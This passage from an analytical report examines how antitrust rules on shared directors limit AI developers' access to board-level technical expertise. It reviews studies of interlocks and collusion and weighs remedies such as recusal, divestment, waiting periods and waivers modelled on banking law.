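Former officials and retired executives are common on these boards and on Anthropic's trust, but academics are not. Kolter appears to be the only full-time professor among OpenAI's directors, and Stubbs is the only one among the current trustees. Current chief executives of other companies hold five of the seats at OpenAI and Anthropic.

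Conflicts explain part of this pattern. None of the outside directors named at OpenAI or Anthropic is known to work for a competing frontier developer, and those developers employ many of the people with recent experience training the largest models. The two machine learning researchers on OpenAI's board came from a university and a government agency. Christiano last worked for a frontier developer in 2021, so his direct experience training such models is several years old.

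But conflicts do not explain why boards appoint so few people like Kolter. Many professors have no current job at an AI company, and OpenAI allows directors to have commercial ties. In July 2026, it filled two seats with the heads of two financial companies. In the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Taylor said their experience would be valuable as OpenAI served more businesses and people. Anthropic likewise emphasized Narasimhan's record of developing medicines in a heavily regulated industry.

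Plans to go public give boards another reason to prefer executives. A listed company needs directors who can oversee its accounts, and directors who have run large public companies may reassure investors. OpenAI's finance chief has told staff that the company will be public in 2027 or sooner. A machine learning professor would add technical knowledge but might not meet these needs.

The type of conflict probably matters too. Andreessen's tie to Meta's competitors is financial, but senior researchers more often work for a competitor, and a job is harder to combine with a board seat than an investment is. Boards may therefore find it easier to appoint an investor than a scientist, even when the investor has more to gain from a competitor's success.

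## What studies show about shared directors, expertise and competition

Most studies find that competitors compete less after they begin sharing directors. Other studies find that directors who know an industry well help the companies they serve, but those studies mostly did not look at direct competitors. The two groups of findings are therefore hard to weigh against each other.

### How common interlocks are

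The broadest count comes from Miles and colleagues, who used PitchBook data on 75,028 public and private companies with an office in North America. PitchBook, which sells information about companies to investors, listed at least five directors for 21,294 of them. In that group, 1,730 companies (8.1%) had a director who also sat on the board of a direct competitor. Including investor-level interlocks, in which two colleagues at one investment firm sit on the boards of competing companies, brought the total to 2,848 companies (13.4%).

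| Companies with at least five known directors | Share a person with a competitor | Have either kind of interlock |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | 8.1% | 13.4% |
| Information technology | 9.5% | 16.9% |
| Healthcare | 12.6% | 20.5% |
| Pharmaceuticals and biotechnology (part of healthcare) | 18.2% | 30.1% |

Earlier researchers defined competitors more loosely. Yaron Nili found 2,180 overlaps among 1,500 large listed companies in 2016, but he counted any two companies with the same industry code as competitors, which could include a maker of sinks and a maker of toilets. PitchBook tries to list actual competitors, using its own staff's research, outside data and online search patterns. It does not disclose the details of its method, so Miles and colleagues could not check the lists. They also counted two companies as competitors if only one appeared on the other's list, so a start-up that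 names Google as its rival could count even if Google is unaware of it.

The count of interlocks is probably too low because some directors are missing from the data. PitchBook listed an average of 3.5 directors per company, although even small listed companies have about eight. Only 5.4% of all 75,028 companies had an interlock of either kind, and the share rose steadily as the researchers limited the sample to companies with more known directors. Miles and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a minimum.

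Many of these interlocks may be legal. The investor-level cases depend on deputization, which courts have not settled. Even the 8.1% probably includes lawful cases, because PitchBook's lists include advisory board members and observers. Of the 2,848 companies, 332 had less than $5 million in revenue and another 931 had no revenue data, so the exemptions for small overlaps could cover many of them. A few cases involve a parent company and its subsidiary. Excluding majority-owned subsidiaries lowered the overall rate from 13.4% to 12.9%.

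In about two-thirds of the 1,777 cases where one person served two competitors, that person worked for an investment firm, and in 36% of cases the firm had invested in both companies. The count is therefore weak evidence of how many scientists sit on competing boards, but it does show that section 8 has not kept competitors from sharing directors. Weak enforcement is one likely reason. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Interlocking Directorates, Competition, and Innovation* (2025), only 11 of the 2,368 antitrust cases that the Justice Department filed up to 2022 concerned interlocks.

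### Prices, profits and new products

In *Board Connections, Firm Profitability, and Product Market Actions*, Gopalan, Li and Zaldokas (2026) studied listed US companies that gained a board link to a competitor between 1999 and 2018. They found 1,493 new direct links, in which two competitors shared a director, and 4,085 indirect links, in which a director of each competitor sat on the board of the same third company. They matched each newly linked company with a similar one in the same industry and compared how the two changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences.

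In the three years after a direct link, a company's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what it sells) rose by 0.8 percentage points relative to its match. After an indirect link it rose by 0.4 points.

Higher margins could come from better management, so Gopalan and colleagues also examined shop prices for 2.7 million consumer products. After a direct link, a company's prices rose 0.22 percentage points a quarter faster (about 0.9 points a year) in the product categories where it competed with the linked company than in its other categories. A new chief executive or a better accounting system would be unlikely to raise prices only where the two companies compete. The linked companies also introduced about two fewer new products per quarter.

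The main problem with these results is that boards choose their own directors. A company with good prospects may find it easier to recruit an industry expert, who is likely to sit on a competitor's board already, and its profits might have risen anyway. To test this, Gopalan and colleagues looked at indirect links that arose only because another company changed its board, and found that profits rose by a similar amount. This addresses the problem well for indirect links, but does not fully resolve it for direct links, which are the ones section 8 forbids. They also found no significant change in patenting or research collaboration, so better technical advice probably does not explain the higher profits.

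They also looked at convictions for collusion. Pairs of companies with a direct link had a 0.058% chance of having an active case that ended in conviction, compared with 0.004% for pairs three steps apart in the network of directors. The first rate is many times the second, but it is still only about one pair in 1,700. The comparison shows only a correlation, and companies in the same line of business are more likely both to share directors and to have something to collude about.

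Prices are easier to study in the airline industry, because each route is a separate market with public data on seats and fares. Colombo counted 47 board connections among the seven largest traditional US airlines. When directors of two competing airlines sat together on a third company's board, the airlines offered fewer seats and charged more, according to a summary in *Interlocking Directorates and Competition in Banking* (Barone, Schivardi and Sette, 2025).

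Not every study finds higher prices. Eldar and co-authors (2026) examined directors shared by companies in the same industry that have large investors in common, especially in pharmaceuticals. These directors were associated with more similar products and lower markups, meaning prices closer to cost. In their model, a shared director spreads information about which products work, so each company is more likely to succeed, but the companies also compete more directly.

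The same study links shared directors to less exploratory innovation, which is research outside the areas a company already knows. This fits a finding by Felipe Cabezon and Gerard Hoberg, reported by Miles and colleagues, that companies with overlapping directors leak intellectual property to each other and tend to "herd" into similar products. Other researchers have instead found that linked competitors sell less similar products and earn more. Economists thus disagree about whether shared directors make competitors more alike or help them avoid competing directly. Customers might pay less if competitors become more alike, but they could still lose if companies explored fewer new ideas.

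### Italy's ban on shared bank directors

Barone and colleagues have the strongest evidence of cause and effect. In December 2011, during a debt crisis, a new Italian government unexpectedly banned anyone from holding top posts at two competing banking groups. People with two such posts had until the end of April 2012 to give one up. Because the law forced the links between banks to end, the change could not reflect the banks' own plans or prospects.

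Because many Italian companies borrow from several banks, Barone and colleagues could compare the interest that one company paid, in the same quarter, to a bank that had shared a director with a local competitor and to a bank that had not. They could also compare the same bank's loans in different provinces, since a bank might have shared a director with a competitor in one province but not with any in another. Their data covered more than 190,000 borrowers.

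After the ban, rates at the previously interlocked banks fell by 14 basis points (0.14 percentage points) relative to other loans. The average rate on the affected loans had been about 9.3%, so borrowers saved roughly 1.5% of their interest bill. The rate reduction doubled to 29 basis points after three years. Barone and colleagues consider 14 basis points a lower bound, because the ban may also have lowered some of the rates they used for comparison. With fewer statistical controls, the estimate was as high as 32 basis points.

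Barone and colleagues found that banks did not lend less after the ban. Lending should have fallen if shared directors had been helping borrowers by giving banks better information about who could repay. Companies that had borrowed more from banks with shared directors went on to invest and hire more.

The result could still be wrong if something else lowered rates at the same time, only at these banks and only in the provinces where they had interlocked competitors. Barone and colleagues could not think of a plausible example. A bigger limitation in applying the result to other industries is that the banks they studied together held at least 20% of a local market. Competitors with less market power may have less to gain from coordinating.

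### Agreements not to hire each other's staff

Herrera-Caicedo, Jeffers and Prager (2025), in *Collusion through Common Leadership*, studied technology companies that competed for scarce engineers, which makes their setting the closest to AI. In the 2000s, dozens of companies, mostly in Silicon Valley, secretly agreed not to recruit one another's staff. Lawsuits later exposed emails and lists naming the companies in each agreement, so the researchers did not have to infer collusion from wages or prices.

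They took 43 companies that each had at least one such agreement, which gave 902 possible pairs. They tested whether a pair was more likely to have an agreement after the two companies began to share a director or senior executive. The rate was 1.2% without a shared leader, and having one raised it by 11 percentage points, to about 12%. Miles and colleagues cite about 13%, from an earlier draft. The American Antitrust Institute's *Does Common Leadership Facilitate Collusion?* notes that the *Journal of Political Economy* has accepted the paper.

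Court records show how a person with ties to two companies could help them avoid competing for staff. In 2005, Steve Jobs of Apple asked Google to stop recruiting Apple's employees. Within two weeks, Bill Campbell, who had a leading role at both companies, had mediated an agreement between them. Eric Schmidt of Google testified that Google did not want to cold-call staff at its board members' companies.

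Herrera-Caicedo and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the companies appointed shared leaders because they already planned to collude, but they give several reasons to doubt it. Apple had agreements with Nike and the clothing retailer J. Crew, which shared leaders with Apple but hardly competed with it for staff. Google tried and failed to reach an agreement with Facebook, with which it shared no leader at the time. The effect also peaked two years after the shared leader arrived, which seems slow if the companies appointed the leader in order to collude.

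A more serious weakness is that only 47 pairs of companies ever shared a leader, and only about 15 of those had an agreement. When the researchers limited the analysis to pairs that shared a leader, or to pairs that had an agreement, the estimated effect was larger but no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The other 42 or so agreements were between companies that never shared a leader in those years, so a ban on shared leaders would not have affected most of the agreements unless some of them spread from the companies that did share leaders.

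All 43 companies were also known colluders, at a time when the government rarely enforced antitrust law in labor markets. Jessica Jeffers, a co-author of the study, warns in Murray's *Shared Leadership Fuels Collusion Between Firms* that the effect may be smaller in the wider economy. But Miles and colleagues cite research by Taylor Begley, Peter Haslag and Daniel Weagley that found a similar pattern outside this group, with fewer employees moving between two companies once the companies share a director.

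AI developers have a similar motive to collude, because they compete for a small number of highly paid researchers. Section 8 might not prevent collusion, because how closely two companies' products competed did not help predict whether they colluded.

### The benefits of directors who know the industry

The best evidence that shared directors can help comes from start-ups. Directors normally have a duty not to take their company's business opportunities for themselves or pass them to another company. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Common Venture Capital Investors Are Reshaping the Startup Landscape* (2024), eight states let companies waive this duty between 2000 and 2016. The waivers made it safer for a venture capitalist to sit on the boards of several start-ups in one industry.

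*Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth* (Eldar and Grennan, 2023) compared start-ups before and after these changes. Afterwards, venture firms invested more within a single industry, and more start-ups shared directors. Start-ups whose investors also backed others in their industry raised more money, failed less often and were more likely to be sold successfully or listed on the stock market. Most of the benefit came from directors who served on several boards, apparently because they passed on useful information.

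States adopted the waivers at different times, so a general boom in start-ups is less likely to explain the results. But a state that passed such a law may have become more attractive to investors in other ways. Miles and colleagues also point out that start-ups in the same industry do not necessarily compete.

A start-up can succeed without its customers gaining anything. Gopalan and colleagues found that the same waivers made links between listed competitors more common and increased the effect of those links on profits. The two studies may both describe directors carrying information between companies, and differ mainly in whether they measure the effect on the company or on its customers. The survival of a start-up with a new product probably benefits customers too, but this is less clear for an established company that already has few rivals.

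Dass, Kini and colleagues (2014), in *Board Expertise*, studied directors who held posts in a company's supplier or customer industries. These directors had a significant effect on the company's value, especially where outsiders found it hard to get information about the related industry, and they helped companies cope with industry shocks. *Directors’ Informational Role in Corporate Voluntary Disclosure* links the same kind of director to more accurate management forecasts. Companies with more market power were more likely to have such directors, so companies with these directors may have differed from others in ways that also affected their value.

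Dass and colleagues note that people with current expertise in a company's industry are well suited to advise it and monitor its managers, but that antitrust law rules out directors from its competitors. The closest legal substitute is a director from a supplier or customer. A hospital chain that buys AI products could appoint an employee of an AI developer. An AI developer could appoint someone from a chip designer or a large customer, but that person might know little about training models.

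Miles and colleagues report that Fabrizia Sarto and Sara Saggese studied privately held Italian high-tech companies and found that the companies put more into innovation as their boards gained industry expertise, but only up to a point. Boards with the most expertise did worse than those with a moderate amount. One possible reason is that people with similar careers share the same assumptions. A board with no AI expert is probably far from the point where more expertise stops helping.

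*The Supply of Corporate Directors and Board Independence* (2013), by Anzhela Knyazeva, Diana Knyazeva and Ronald Masulis, examines how the local supply of potential directors affects boards. Herrera-Caicedo and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger pools of potential leaders improve productivity, and add that allowing companies to share leaders makes the pool larger. The argument is reasonable, but AI developers face a different kind of shortage. A manufacturer in a remote town may lack qualified directors of every kind, while an AI developer in San Francisco has plenty of experienced directors nearby but few who have trained a frontier model.

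### Has anyone measured what a ban costs?

None of these studies measures the expertise a board loses when the law forbids it to appoint someone, but *The Value of Firm Networks*, by Faia, Mayer and Pezone, comes closest. It examines how share prices responded to the same Italian ban that Barone and colleagues studied. The ban removed links throughout Italian business because bankers and insurers sat on so many boards. Companies that stood to lose connections fell in value when the government announced the ban. A company whose position in the network improved by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, had stock returns 0.9 percentage points higher than others over three days.

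Investors evidently valued the connections. But for banks, some of that value could have come from overcharging borrowers, as Barone and colleagues found. In that case, part of any loss to shareholders is a gain to customers. Faia and colleagues acknowledge that connections may raise a company's value by helping it collude.

Collusion between banks does not easily explain the whole effect, since Faia and colleagues found a similar, though generally weaker, pattern among companies that the ban did not directly affect. They conclude that connections mainly helped outsiders learn about a company and trust it. The effect was strongest for companies that few analysts followed. They also tested whether well-connected boards learn more from other companies, assuming that young and fast-growing companies would benefit most, and found no evidence of this. This gives little support to the idea that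 the ban deprived boards of valuable knowledge, but the test was indirect and did not measure technical skill.

A better test would follow the boards that have lost directors to section 8 since 2022. A researcher could record each director's expertise, how long the seat stayed empty, who filled it, and whether the board's later decisions turned out worse than those of similar companies. The test would still miss candidates whom nominating committees never approached because of a conflict, and they may be the larger loss.

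### How far the results apply to AI companies

The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit, at least for direct competitors. Studies have found harm in several industries, and the Italian study rules out most other explanations. The studies of benefit mostly concern suppliers, customers and start-ups in the same industry, whose directors a company can often appoint legally. They show that industry knowledge is valuable, but not that a company has to get it from a competitor's directors.

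The size of either effect among AI developers is less clear. Banks cannot easily see what their competitors charge each borrower, so a shared director gives them information they need to coordinate. AI developers publish many of their prices, and a director is more likely to reveal research plans than prices. The findings on innovation are therefore the most relevant, but they are also the least settled. Eldar and co-authors report that shared directors are associated with less exploratory research, but this does not prove that the directors caused it.

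The studies of listed companies report averages across thousands of firms, most of which could replace a departing director with someone of similar ability. A company that loses one of the few available specialists in training large models may be unable to replace them, so a ban could harm it much more than the average firm. But the same scarcity makes a shared specialist more dangerous to competition, because that person would understand each company's secrets well enough to use them at the other.

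Biotechnology looks like the best comparison, since its start-ups also depend on venture capital and scarce scientists and can spend years on research before they sell anything. Biotechnology companies often share directors, which may be because they find it hard to recruit experts without ties to competitors, or equally because a few venture firms invest across the industry. Conflicts are easier to avoid in biotechnology, however, because a scientist can advise one company on cancer drugs and another on heart disease with little overlap, whereas companies that make general-purpose AI models compete for many of the same customers.

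There are also too few leading AI developers for this kind of research. Six companies form only 15 pairs, and Herrera-Caicedo and colleagues got imprecise results for some questions even with 902 pairs. Judgments about these companies will have to rely on evidence from other industries and on individual cases, such as those of the directors who left OpenAI.

The type of director probably also matters. A venture capitalist whose firm owns part of both companies profits if they stop competing. An executive of one company has a similar reason to protect it. Herrera-Caicedo and colleagues found tentative signs that links through executives led to collusion at least as often as links through independent directors. A professor who owns no shares in either company has much less to gain. The studies do not report separate results for such professors, so their estimates may overstate the harm these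 directors would do.

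## Ways of seating experts who have conflicts

A company can sometimes appoint an expert despite ties to a competitor. It can keep the expert out of certain decisions, limit what the expert sees, or ask the expert to cut the tie before joining. The nature of the tie determines which of these works. If section 8 forbids the appointment, the expert has to give up one of the two posts.

### Recusal in practice

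Under recusal, the director tells the board about the interest before joining and whenever it changes, and the company secretary checks each agenda against the list of interests. When an item involves one of them, the director leaves before the discussion starts, since abstaining from the vote was not enough in *Weinberger*. The minutes record what she disclosed, when she left and returned, and who voted. If a shareholder sues years later, those minutes may be the best evidence that she stayed out of the decision.

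A director who is recused from an item should not read the board papers for it. Rooney and colleagues, writing in CPI Antitrust Chronicle, say recusal covers board discussions and any information about the competing business.

Shareholders may find it hard to tell when recusal is needed. Nili (2023), in *Horizontal Directors Revisited*, examined 100 US companies' disclosures about their directors. Ninety-seven companies named the other boards their directors served on, but only 24 described those other companies or their industries.

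How much a board loses through recusal depends on how much of its work involves the competitor in which a director has a stake. The invented agenda below is for the board of an AI developer, where one director is a machine learning researcher who owns $50 million of shares in a competing developer.

| Agenda item | Area | Does it touch the rival? | Would AI expertise help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contract for computing power | Compute | Yes: the rival wants the same chips | Yes |
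| 2. Budget for the next training run | Compute | Yes: the new model could overtake the rival's | Yes |
| 3. Release date of the next model | Releases | Yes: the rival plans a release that month | Yes |
| 4. Whether to let anyone download the model | Releases | Yes: the rival could study it and lose customers to it | Yes |
| 5. Safety tests of the next model | Safety | Yes: a delay would help the rival | Yes |
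| 6. Policy on users at risk of self-harm | Safety | No | Yes |
| 7. Pay offers to researchers | Hiring | Yes: the rival employs them | Yes |
| 8. New head of finance | Hiring | No | No |
| 9. Quarterly accounts | Other | No | No |
| 10. Choice of auditor | Other | No | No |

Six of the ten agenda items involve the rival: both items on compute, both on releases, one of the two on safety and one of the two on hiring. AI expertise would help with all six, but the researcher would have to leave the room for them. She would stay for the accounts, the auditor, the head of finance and the other safety item, which is the only one of these four that needs her expertise.

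The board could use a narrower test and ask her to leave only when the rival is directly involved, as in the chip contract and the pay offers. She could then help with five of the seven items. That might be reasonable if she owned $20,000 of shares, because no decision about a training budget would noticeably change her wealth. With $50 million at stake, a court could well find that she had a material interest in four of those five items too.

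Recusal works much better at a company that buys AI but doesn't develop it. If the same researcher sat on a hospital chain's board, her shares would rarely matter except when the chain chose an AI supplier. Recusal also suits a professor who has a research grant from a rival, if the grant is small and the board seldom discusses the rival.

Recusal can also stop working as companies change, which was the reason Apple (2009) gave for Eric Schmidt's departure from its board.

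### Why recusal does not cure a section 8 breach

Section 8 forbids holding both posts, so a director who leaves the room for every item about the rival still breaks it.

Rooney and colleagues still recommend recusal, because the laws against collusion, unlike section 8, have no exemption for small overlaps. If two companies raise prices at the same time, a plaintiff might argue that they colluded through their shared director, even if the interlock was legal under section 8. A record of careful recusals would help the companies answer that charge.

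### Limits on information

A company can also restrict what a person with a conflict may see, as OpenAI's rule does for investors who make non-passive investments in its competitors. In a sworn statement quoted by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Sam Altman denied telling investors in the October 2024 funding round that they could not back competitors at all. He said he understood the limit on access to be standard in the industry.

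OpenAI's lawyers argued that active investors in a new business can offer it management and financial expertise, and can do so more effectively if they know its secrets. That knowledge could harm competition if the investor were equally involved with a rival. The judge treated this as a possible justification but did not decide whether it was OpenAI's real reason.

A general ban on receiving confidential information would leave a director unable to carry out the legal duties of the role. An investor who loses access to that information can still hold shares, but a director has to vote on the training budget and could not responsibly approve billions of dollars of spending without knowing what it was for. Delaware law also gives directors a right to see company records for purposes reasonably related to their role.

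A board might be able to seat an expert who has a conflict by restricting only some of what she sees. It could give research plans to a committee that excludes her, and show her the safety tests of models that are nearly ready for release. She could ask how the tests were run and what they would have missed, while seeing fewer of the secrets most useful to a rival. But some safety questions depend on how the company trained the model, so she might have to choose between giving incomplete advice and learning the training method.

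Investment firms can use a firewall, which bars colleagues who sit on different boards from exchanging confidential information. A firewall does not help when one person serves two companies, because she cannot separate what she learned at one from what she knows at the other. It is also hard for outsiders to check, because two partners in the same office can talk without leaving a record.

Contracts can specify in advance what a director may do elsewhere. Nili cites a Delaware case in which Alarm.com sued the investment firm ABS Capital Partners over trade secrets. The court dismissed the claim because the parties' agreements had allowed a director to take part in competing businesses. An expert might insist on such terms before accepting a seat, but the company would then find it harder to sue if its secrets reached a rival.

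A company could also hire the expert as an adviser and ask only specific questions, such as whether a type of safety test is reliable. The adviser has no vote and sees only what the company chooses to show, which makes the conflict easier to contain. But management could choose not to ask the most awkward questions. Advisers can also harm competition. Miles and colleagues cite research by Mark Lemley and Matthew Wansley on large companies that fund start-ups and place employees on the start-ups' boards, sometimes only as advisers. These employees can steer the start-up away from competing and pass information back to their employer.

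### Selling shares and blind trusts

Selling is the simplest remedy when an expert owns shares in a rival, because it removes the financial interest completely. If the shares trade on a stock exchange, the main cost is usually tax on the gain. US federal officials who must sell shares to avoid a conflict can often postpone that tax, but company directors have no equivalent relief.

A blind trust lets someone keep their wealth without knowing how it is invested. The owner transfers shares to an independent trustee, who can sell them and buy others without telling the owner. The owner knows what went into the trust, so it becomes blind only as the trustee replaces the original shares.

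Neither remedy works for illiquid private stock, because a trustee, like the owner, may need the company's consent to sell. The company may also have to approve the transfer to the trust. If the scientist in the earlier example put the $70 million of OpenAI shares she could not sell into a trust, she would still know exactly what the trust owned, and that her fortune depended on OpenAI's success, until OpenAI held another sale or went public.

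A board could appoint her anyway, on condition that she sell her shares at the first opportunity and recuse herself until then. This is a reasonable compromise if the rival plans to list its shares within a year. If it has no such plans, the recusal could last for her whole term. She could also give the shares to charity if the rival allowed it, but few people would give up $70 million to join a board.

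### Waiting periods

Section 8 does not require a waiting period, but an expert who leaves a rival can spend some months away from the industry before joining the board. The wait gives the rival's secrets time to lose their value. It can also give her time to sell shares, and it shows her former colleagues that she did not take a plan straight to a competitor.

The expert's own knowledge also loses value while she waits. Suppose the rival's secrets lose half their value every six months, while her general skill takes two years to lose half. After a year, the secrets keep 25% of their value and her skill keeps about 71%, so the wait removes most of the danger and preserves most of the benefit. If both lose half their value in a year, a one-year wait halves the benefit along with the danger.

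Nobody has measured these rates for AI, but they probably differ by type of knowledge. A release date is useless to a competitor once the model is out, while the ability to notice that a test is too easy, or that a chart leaves out a failed experiment, should last for years. A board that mainly wants someone to question management's claims can therefore accept a long wait. If it wants someone who knows how the newest models are trained, even six months could remove much of the benefit.

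Someone also has to support the expert during the wait. A university post would keep her skills current, but she would no longer see the leading developers' unpublished results.

### Paying experts for what they give up

A company could offer more money to people who must leave a job or forfeit shares. Suppose a researcher earns $1 million a year at a rival and would lose $6 million of unvested shares by leaving. Over a three-year term, she would give up $9 million. A director's fee of $350,000 a year would total $1.05 million, so the company would have to add almost $8 million to make up the difference, unless she found other work.

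A large AI developer could easily afford this, but the payment would far exceed the NYSE's $120,000 limit, so she would not count as an independent director.

The company could avoid the limit by calling the whole amount a director's fee. But then she would receive about $3 million a year for a seat that she might lose if the chief executive and the other directors turned against her. The board wanted her to challenge management, and the more the company pays her, the more money she risks losing by doing so. Other directors might also ask for the same fee.

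A company could pay an expert director in its own shares, which she could sell only after several years. This would at least tie her wealth to the company she oversees. It would not completely remove her conflict of interest, because a director with a large shareholding may be reluctant to delay a profitable release over a safety concern.

A company could also offer to replace a competitor's grant to a professor's laboratory, so that her doctoral students keep their positions. If the grant were $2 million a year and her university had $5 billion in revenue, the payment would be far below the 2% limit in the NYSE's test for payments to a director's employer. But her laboratory would then depend on the company whose managers she was supposed to question. A grant from a charity or the government would be better, if she could get one.

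### How banking law deals with a shortage of managers

Section 8 does not apply to banks, which have a separate law on shared managers. That law's exemptions show how section 8 could take a shortage of experts into account.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency enforces the rules for national banks and federal savings associations, which are in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Management Official Interlocks* (1996). In general, a director or senior executive of one institution may not serve an unaffiliated one if both have offices in the same town. The ban extends to the whole metropolitan area if each has at least $50 million in assets, and to the whole country if each has more than $10 billion. The Federal Reserve's *Compliance Guide to Small Entities* describes a similar rule, Regulation L.

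A bank can ask the OCC for an exemption. The OCC may grant one if the interlock would not create a monopoly or substantially lessen competition, and would not threaten the bank's safety and soundness. The OCC presumes that competition is safe, unless there is evidence otherwise, if the bank that wants the manager meets any of these conditions:

- It received its charter less than two years ago.
- It is in "troubled condition", as the OCC defines that term.
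- It mainly serves low- and moderate-income areas.
- Women or members of a minority group control or manage it.

An exemption based on one of these presumptions normally lasts three years, which gives a new bank time to find or train its own manager. Two banks do not need to apply if together they hold no more than 20% of the deposits in each area where both have offices, and at most one of them exceeds the $10 billion threshold. They must check every year that they still qualify.

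An earlier version dealt with scarce expertise more directly. The Federal Register's *Management Official Interlocks* (1996) explains that, under a 1994 law, a bank's board could certify that nobody else in its community with the necessary expertise was willing and legally allowed to serve. The regulator then had to find that the candidate was "critical" to the bank's safe and sound operation and that the interlock would not harm competition.

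The regulators worried that a strict reading of "critical" would make the exemption useless, because almost no bank would fail without one particular person. They decided that the person only had to be important to restoring or maintaining safe operations. They also relaxed the ban for very small banks in the same metropolitan area, partly to increase the supply of managers. The current general exemption, which dates from 1999, does not require a board to certify that it could find nobody else.

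An AI developer would find it hard to make that certification honestly. A small bank could limit its search to one town, but an AI developer recruits worldwide, and some of the available professors and former employees have no current tie to a rival. The developer might have a better case if it needed someone who had recently trained a frontier model. Even then, the regulator would have to judge whether the board needed that experience or had written the job description to fit one person.

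The presumption for new banks would be easier to adapt. An AI start-up less than two years old could share an expert with an established company for three years, then find a replacement. Many start-ups can already do this because their competing sales are too low for section 8 to apply, so the exemption would mainly help those whose sales grow quickly.

Banking law also has a clearer test for deputization. It covers a person or firm whose representative serves as a manager, but only if the OCC finds an express or implied agreement that the representative will act on that person's or firm's behalf. A similar test in section 8 would reassure a scientist whom a start-up had recruited without her employer's involvement. The bank rules are stricter than section 8 in that they cover advisory directors at institutions with at least $100 million in assets.

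The main difference is that bank regulators already supervise the institutions that apply to them. The FTC and the Justice Department do not oversee AI developers in this way, so they would know less about each company and might take longer to decide.

### Proposals to relax section 8

Nili thinks other industries could adopt a system like Regulation L at a reasonable cost. A person who wanted to join a competitor's board would first apply for a waiver. In one version, the company would file a public notice, and the FTC would have 20 days to object before approval became automatic. Shareholders and stock exchanges could also respond to the notice. Companies would know in advance whether an appointment was safe, which might help experts whom boards now reject out of caution.

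Miles and colleagues propose a notification system mainly to stop harmful appointments. They suggest that the duty to notify might apply only to companies above a certain size or to pairs of companies in highly innovative industries. An appointment would not take effect during a waiting period unless officials approved it. Officials could allow a useful interlock by sending a "no action" letter, a promise not to bring a case.

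They think such a letter is most justified when an industry is short of expertise and has enough competitors that collusion seems unlikely. Developers of frontier models may meet the first condition but probably not the second, because there are so few of them. The idea fits specialized AI companies better, such as the many start-ups that make software for reading medical scans.

Nili would also limit section 8 to concentrated industries. One measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. Six AI developers with equal shares would have an HHI of about 1,667. If their shares were 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 5% and 5%, it would be 2,600. The US merger guidelines of 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so with that cutoff the six could share directors in the first case but not in the second. Yet six equal companies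 might collude more easily than six unequal ones, because their interests are more similar.

Miles and colleagues object that economists no longer regard concentration as a sufficient measure of competition. They add that the law should keep industries from becoming concentrated because competition is very hard to restore afterwards. An AI market that looks competitive today could depend on a few companies in two years, and those companies might by then have shared directors for some time.

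In a 2007 article, Benjamin Gerber argued for narrowing the present broad definition of competitors. According to Rooney and colleagues, the appeals court in *TRW* considered whether customers could substitute one product for the other, but also whether the industry saw the products as competing, whether companies made them in similar ways and whether they had distinct customers. Two companies that train language models, one for lawyers and one for game designers, might therefore count as competitors partly because their methods are alike.

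Some plaintiffs have interpreted "competitor" even more broadly. Hale and Philipoom (2023), in *Who Is a Competitor Under Section 8*, describe a lawsuit over a link between eBay and the New York Times. eBay had told investors that it competed with classified advertising, which the newspaper carried. The court did not decide whether this made the two companies competitors.

Defining competitors by whether customers would substitute one company's products for the other's could let the two specialized AI companies share an expert. It would do little for OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for the same customers under any sensible definition. It would also make cases slower and more expensive, because the government would have to study the market before removing a director.

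### The risk of collusion among a few AI companies

The strongest reason to keep the ban for leading AI developers is that the shortage of experts makes interlocks more dangerous. When few people have the right experience, several companies may want the same director. A director of two companies links one pair, a director of three links three pairs, and a director of all six in the earlier example would link all 15. Waivers that might each look harmless could together connect the whole industry through one person.

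Studies from other industries suggest that such links can raise prices and help companies agree not to hire each other's staff. Regulators could reduce the risk by allowing each person only one waiver, limiting it to three years and refusing anyone with shares in either company. These conditions would favor an independent professor over an executive or investor, but the professor could still reveal a secret by accident.

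A waiver would not remove every legal risk for the companies either. Miles and colleagues want courts to treat interlocks as evidence that competitors had an opportunity to collude. A company that colludes can be fined $100 million or twice its illegal gain, and its victims can claim three times their losses. A cautious board might therefore turn down such a director even with a waiver.

Relaxing section 8 would also help few of the experts with conflicts, because the section already lets most researchers serve on boards. Relaxing it would mostly help officers of AI companies and people who already sit on a competitor's board.

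For most experts, the better remedy therefore depends on the particular tie. The table shows the most promising option for each tie under current law.

| Tie | Most promising remedy | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in a listed rival | Sell them, or use a blind trust that replaces them | The owner may owe a large tax bill or expect the price to rise |
| Shares in a private rival | Sell at the next opportunity and use recusal until then | The rival controls sales, and a trust that cannot sell is not blind |
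| Research money from a rival | Recusal, or a grant from a neutral source | The laboratory may depend on the money or on the rival's computers |
| Job at a rival, but not as an officer | Leave the job, then wait before joining the board | The expert loses pay and up-to-date knowledge |
| Director or officer of a rival covered by section 8 | Resign from one post | Recusal and limits on information do not make the interlock legal |
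| Partner in a firm that funds rivals | Recusal, with a firewall between colleagues | Rivals may come up in most discussions, and deputization may apply |
| Close family tie to a rival's founder | Recusal, if the companies overlap little | The director cannot sell or resign from the tie |
| Job at a supplier or customer | Recusal from decisions about its contracts | The employer may refuse permission |
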